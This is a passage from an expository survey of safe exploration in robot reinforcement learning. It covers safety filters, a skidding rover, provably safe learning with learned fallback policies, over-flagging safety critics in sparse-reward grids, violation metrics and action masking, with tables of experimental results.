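The mistake also slows learning. Until the robot knows where the goal is, it moves to a random neighbouring cell that the filter permits. If it falls down the stairs, someone puts it back at the start. The table gives the averages up to when the robot first reaches the goal.

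| Filter | Shortest route | Moves before first success | Falls before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Blocks the stairwell | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Blocks the stairwell and the mat | 6 | 36 | 0 |

The correct filter doesn't lengthen the route, and it shortens the search. This agrees with Oh and colleagues' theorem on perfect filters and a similar result in *FAITH*. But a filter that misjudges one cell in nine triples the length of both the route and the search. The robot can't correct the error, because it never enters the cell and so never gets evidence that the cell is safe. If the floor below the stairwell were also dangerous, the robot could never reach the goal.

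### Caution in a robot that skids

A rover that skids may land somewhere it did not steer toward, so it has to rule out more ground than one that moves exactly as planned. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends data-based certification to such robots. The rover is given the probability of skidding but not the locations of the hazards. It measures the danger where it stands and uses a Gaussian process to predict the danger elsewhere. It moves only if every place it might land is predicted to be safe and leaves a safe way back.

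The researchers ran 80 trials in eight simulated environments with hazards such as craters. The rover moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally to one side. The comparison method also explores towards a goal but does not account for skidding when classifying ground as safe. To make the test fairer, they let it check its next intended position and replan.

| Method | Reached the goal safely | Violated the limit | Average states explored |
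|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores skidding | 35% | 65% | 564 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 1,747 |

Here the more cautious robot also succeeded more often, because a violation ended the trial. The number of states explored is harder to interpret, because a low number can mean either that the robot failed early or that it found a direct route to the goal. Shinde and colleagues treat a higher number as better, since it shows how long the robot kept going before it succeeded or failed.

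A second experiment shows the downside of caution. In it, the rover could be at any position rather than only on a grid. It still checked where it might land but no longer needed a guaranteed way back. The researchers also tested a relaxed version of each method. Whenever the relaxed version found nowhere new to explore, it narrowed its safety margin by 1%, down to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations. At that margin, a borderline place has about a 7% chance of being unsafe, if the model is right. The researchers ran each method 425 times.

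| Method | Succeeded | Violated the limit | Neither | Average states explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores skidding | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% | 172 |
| Ignores skidding, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% | 180 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% | 267 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 321 |

In almost a quarter of its runs, the strict version neither reached its goal nor broke the limit. Relaxing it led to 77 more successes and 13 more violations. That may be a good trade for a cheap delivery robot, but not for a Mars rover, which can wait for instructions if it is stuck but can't be replaced if it is wrecked. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations mainly to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

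The same trade-off appeared with a simulated arm that had to push past bottles of unknown weight without tipping any too far. When the arm assumed a moderate amount of randomness in its movements, it succeeded in 45 of 55 trials and had two violations. When it assumed slightly more, it had no violations but only 42 successes.

### The price of a hard guarantee

A guarantee of no violations costs less performance when it covers a larger region. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, enlarge the region by learning the fallback policy. Their method, PS2-RL, works as follows:

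1. The designer certifies a small region, for example around a steady hover, where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely.
2. A learner trains a fallback policy in simulation to bring the robot into this region safely and as quickly as possible.
3. A state counts as safe if the fallback policy can reach the region from there within a fixed time without a violation.
4. While another learner trains on the task, a filter changes each proposed action as little as possible to keep the robot among these safe states. The learner's updates take the filter's corrections into account.

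The filter keeps the robot from ever breaking a limit if it starts in a safe state, even when its task policy is untrained. At every step, the filter simulates what the learned fallback policy would do, so nobody has to certify that policy. But the guarantee requires an accurate, deterministic model of the robot's motion. Yun and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on robots with up to ten state variables.

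In both tasks, the robot had to follow a path that leaves the safe region. The car's path wove 2.5 metres to each side of a lane, but the car had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. The drone's path was a loop 3.5 metres high, but the drone had to stay under a 3-metre ceiling. The table gives the typical distance from the path (root mean square) and the share of test episodes without a violation.

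| Method | Car: error | Car: safe | Drone: error | Drone: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| High penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Control barrier function | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed fallback | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned fallback | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

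The low-penalty learner is the closest of these to unconstrained learning. PS2-RL matched its accuracy on the car and beat it on the drone. Safety still limits how accurate the car can be, because the path goes outside the limit. Any car that stays within the limit must have an error of at least 0.35 metres, while a perfect unconstrained car could follow the path exactly.

The rest of the error depends on the method. Both versions of PS2-RL give the same guarantee, but learning the fallback policy roughly halved the error. It also let the car recover from 33% of states, up from 23%, and the drone recover from 84% of the states that mattered for its task, up from 60%.

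Yun and colleagues also tested a drone policy trained without any safety mechanism, adding the filter only for the test. The filtered policy was safe, but PS2-RL, which also uses the filter during training, had about 45% lower position error. This is further evidence for training with the filter.

### False alarms when rewards are sparse

An overcautious robot can sometimes still learn from small rewards along the way, but if the only reward comes at the goal, a robot that never gets there gets no reward to learn from. Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, studied this problem in small grids where the learner has to cross strips of lava to reach the far corner. It can turn left, turn right or move forward, and it receives a reward only when it arrives.

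One existing method uses a safety critic that learns from related tasks. The critic gives every action a value and classifies an action as unsafe if its value is below the average for that state. For example, if three actions have values of 5, 5 and 4, the average is about 4.7, so the third action counts as unsafe even if the agent is on open floor with no hazard nearby. Unless all the values in a state are equal, the critic marks at least one action there as unsafe, whether or not it is dangerous.

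The learner replaced flagged actions 95% of the time. If reaching the goal takes three flagged actions in a row, all three get through only once in 8,000 attempts on average. In the experiments, this learner stayed mostly near the start and earned no reward.

The remedy is to check whether the state is unsafe before checking the action. Doan and colleagues trained a network to convert each image of the grid into 50 numbers, so that safe states lie close together and far from unsafe ones. A state is unsafe if the learner is already in lava or could enter it with its next action. The learner stores the unsafe states it has encountered and compares its current state with a sample of them. If the current state is similar to those in the sample, the critic checks the proposed action. Otherwise the learner takes the action without a check.

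| Learner | Steps into lava | Reward | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | by far the most | some | the whole grid |
| Critic checks every state | fewest | none | mostly near the start |
| Critic checks only states like past unsafe ones | few | highest in two of three grids | the whole grid |

The remedy allowed more violations than the original critic because the learner went to places where violations were possible. Results varied widely between the three training runs in the harder grids. A test that looks only one action ahead is suitable for lava but not for the cart.

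### Why a low violation count can mislead

The critic that checked every state had the best safety record but was useless. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in large robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. They tested these policies on simulated household tasks, such as taking an object from a crowded table without knocking anything over. Software checked every step against formal safety rules but never intervened, so a policy could break a rule and still finish the task.

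Three policies that had not been trained on these tasks completed at most 1.8% of them. They broke no rule in 78% to 83% of trials, but in between half and four-fifths of those trials the arm never touched a task object. When the arm did touch one, it broke a rule in 30% to 54% of trials.

To separate safe behaviour from inactivity, Peng and colleagues use the identity

violation rate = share of trials with contact × violation rate in those trials

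Fine-tuning on safe demonstrations raised the share of trials in which one policy, π0.5, touched a task object from 41% to 84%, and cut its violation rate in those trials from 54% to 21%. Its overall violation rate fell only from 22% to 17.5%. Another policy, SmolVLA, also had a lower violation rate in trials where it touched an object, but its overall rate more than doubled, from 16.8% to 37.3%, because it touched objects much more often.

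Task success can also be a poor guide to safety. Between 6% and 21% of the fine-tuned policies' successful trials included a violation. Two policies completed almost the same share of tasks, about 32%, but one broke a rule in 23.8% of all trials and the other in 17.5%.

ManiGuard tests policies after training and does not measure exploration, but the same problem arises while a robot learns. The total number of violations doesn't show which learner handles danger better, because one may face danger more often than another. Suppose two learners each take 10,000 steps, and the first has 5 violations while the second has 20. If a violation was possible on only 100 of the first learner's steps and on 4,000 of the second's, then the first had a violation on 5% of its exposed steps and the second on 0.5%. The owner still needs the total, since 20 violations do more damage than 5.

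A fair test of safe exploration therefore has to report three things together:

- **Violations** over the whole of training, both in total and per exposed step.
- **Task success**, with successes that included a violation counted separately.
- **Coverage**, such as the share of the safely reachable area that the robot has visited.

Each measure can show something that the others miss. DSRL, a baseline in the TIGER experiments, was cautious but had weak results, and the same was true of safe-support Q-learning when its model of the data was imperfect. High coverage is not always good, because a robot that has already found the best route does not need to visit every corner.

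### When constraints speed up learning

Safety rules can save time if they exclude trials that would have taught the robot little. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, tested this with *action masking*, which converts every action the learner can choose into a permitted one. One version, the ray mask, shrinks the whole range of actions towards the centre of the permitted range:

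new action = c + (distance from c to the permitted limit / distance from c to the full limit) × (action − c)

where c is the centre of the permitted range and both distances run in the direction of the chosen action. After nine pushes, the cart's barrier filter permitted accelerations from −2 to 0.1 metres per second squared, so c is −0.95. The mask turns a full push of 2 into 0.1 and coasting into gentle braking of about −0.6. The barrier filter would leave coasting unchanged and turn every push above 0.1 into the same action. With the mask, different choices still have different results, so the learner can tell them apart.

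Stolz and colleagues compared masking with ordinary PPO and with a method that replaces each forbidden action with a random permitted one. The table gives each method's average return after training, using the best mask for each task in the masking results.

| Simulated task | Share of actions permitted | Ordinary PPO | Random replacement | Best mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal behind an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | 18.6 |
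| Steadying a drone in two dimensions | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Steadying a drone in three dimensions | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 |
| Walking on two legs with limited power | 8% | 1.2 | 235 | 1,942 |

The masked learners also started with higher rewards in the first three tasks, where the permitted actions were the safe ones. In the walking task, exceeding the power limit ended the episode, and more than 92% of possible actions exceeded it, so ordinary PPO had little chance to learn. When the researchers removed the limit, PPO did slightly better than the best mask, but it almost always used actions the limit had forbidden. The limit therefore reduced performance somewhat, though much less than the table suggests.

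Masking also takes more computation. On the walking task, two of the masks took 1.6 and 2.7 times as long as ordinary PPO, and a third was so slow that the researchers left it out. Someone also has to work out which actions are safe in each state, and that can take longer than running the extra trials needed without a mask.

How much time a constraint saves depends on how often the learner would otherwise run into danger. Oh and colleagues tested a filter on a simulated car. When the car had to drive fast around a circle close to a wall, it learned substantially faster with the filter and earned more reward in the end. When it had to reach a goal among pillars, the filter saved little time because the shortest route often avoided the pillars anyway.
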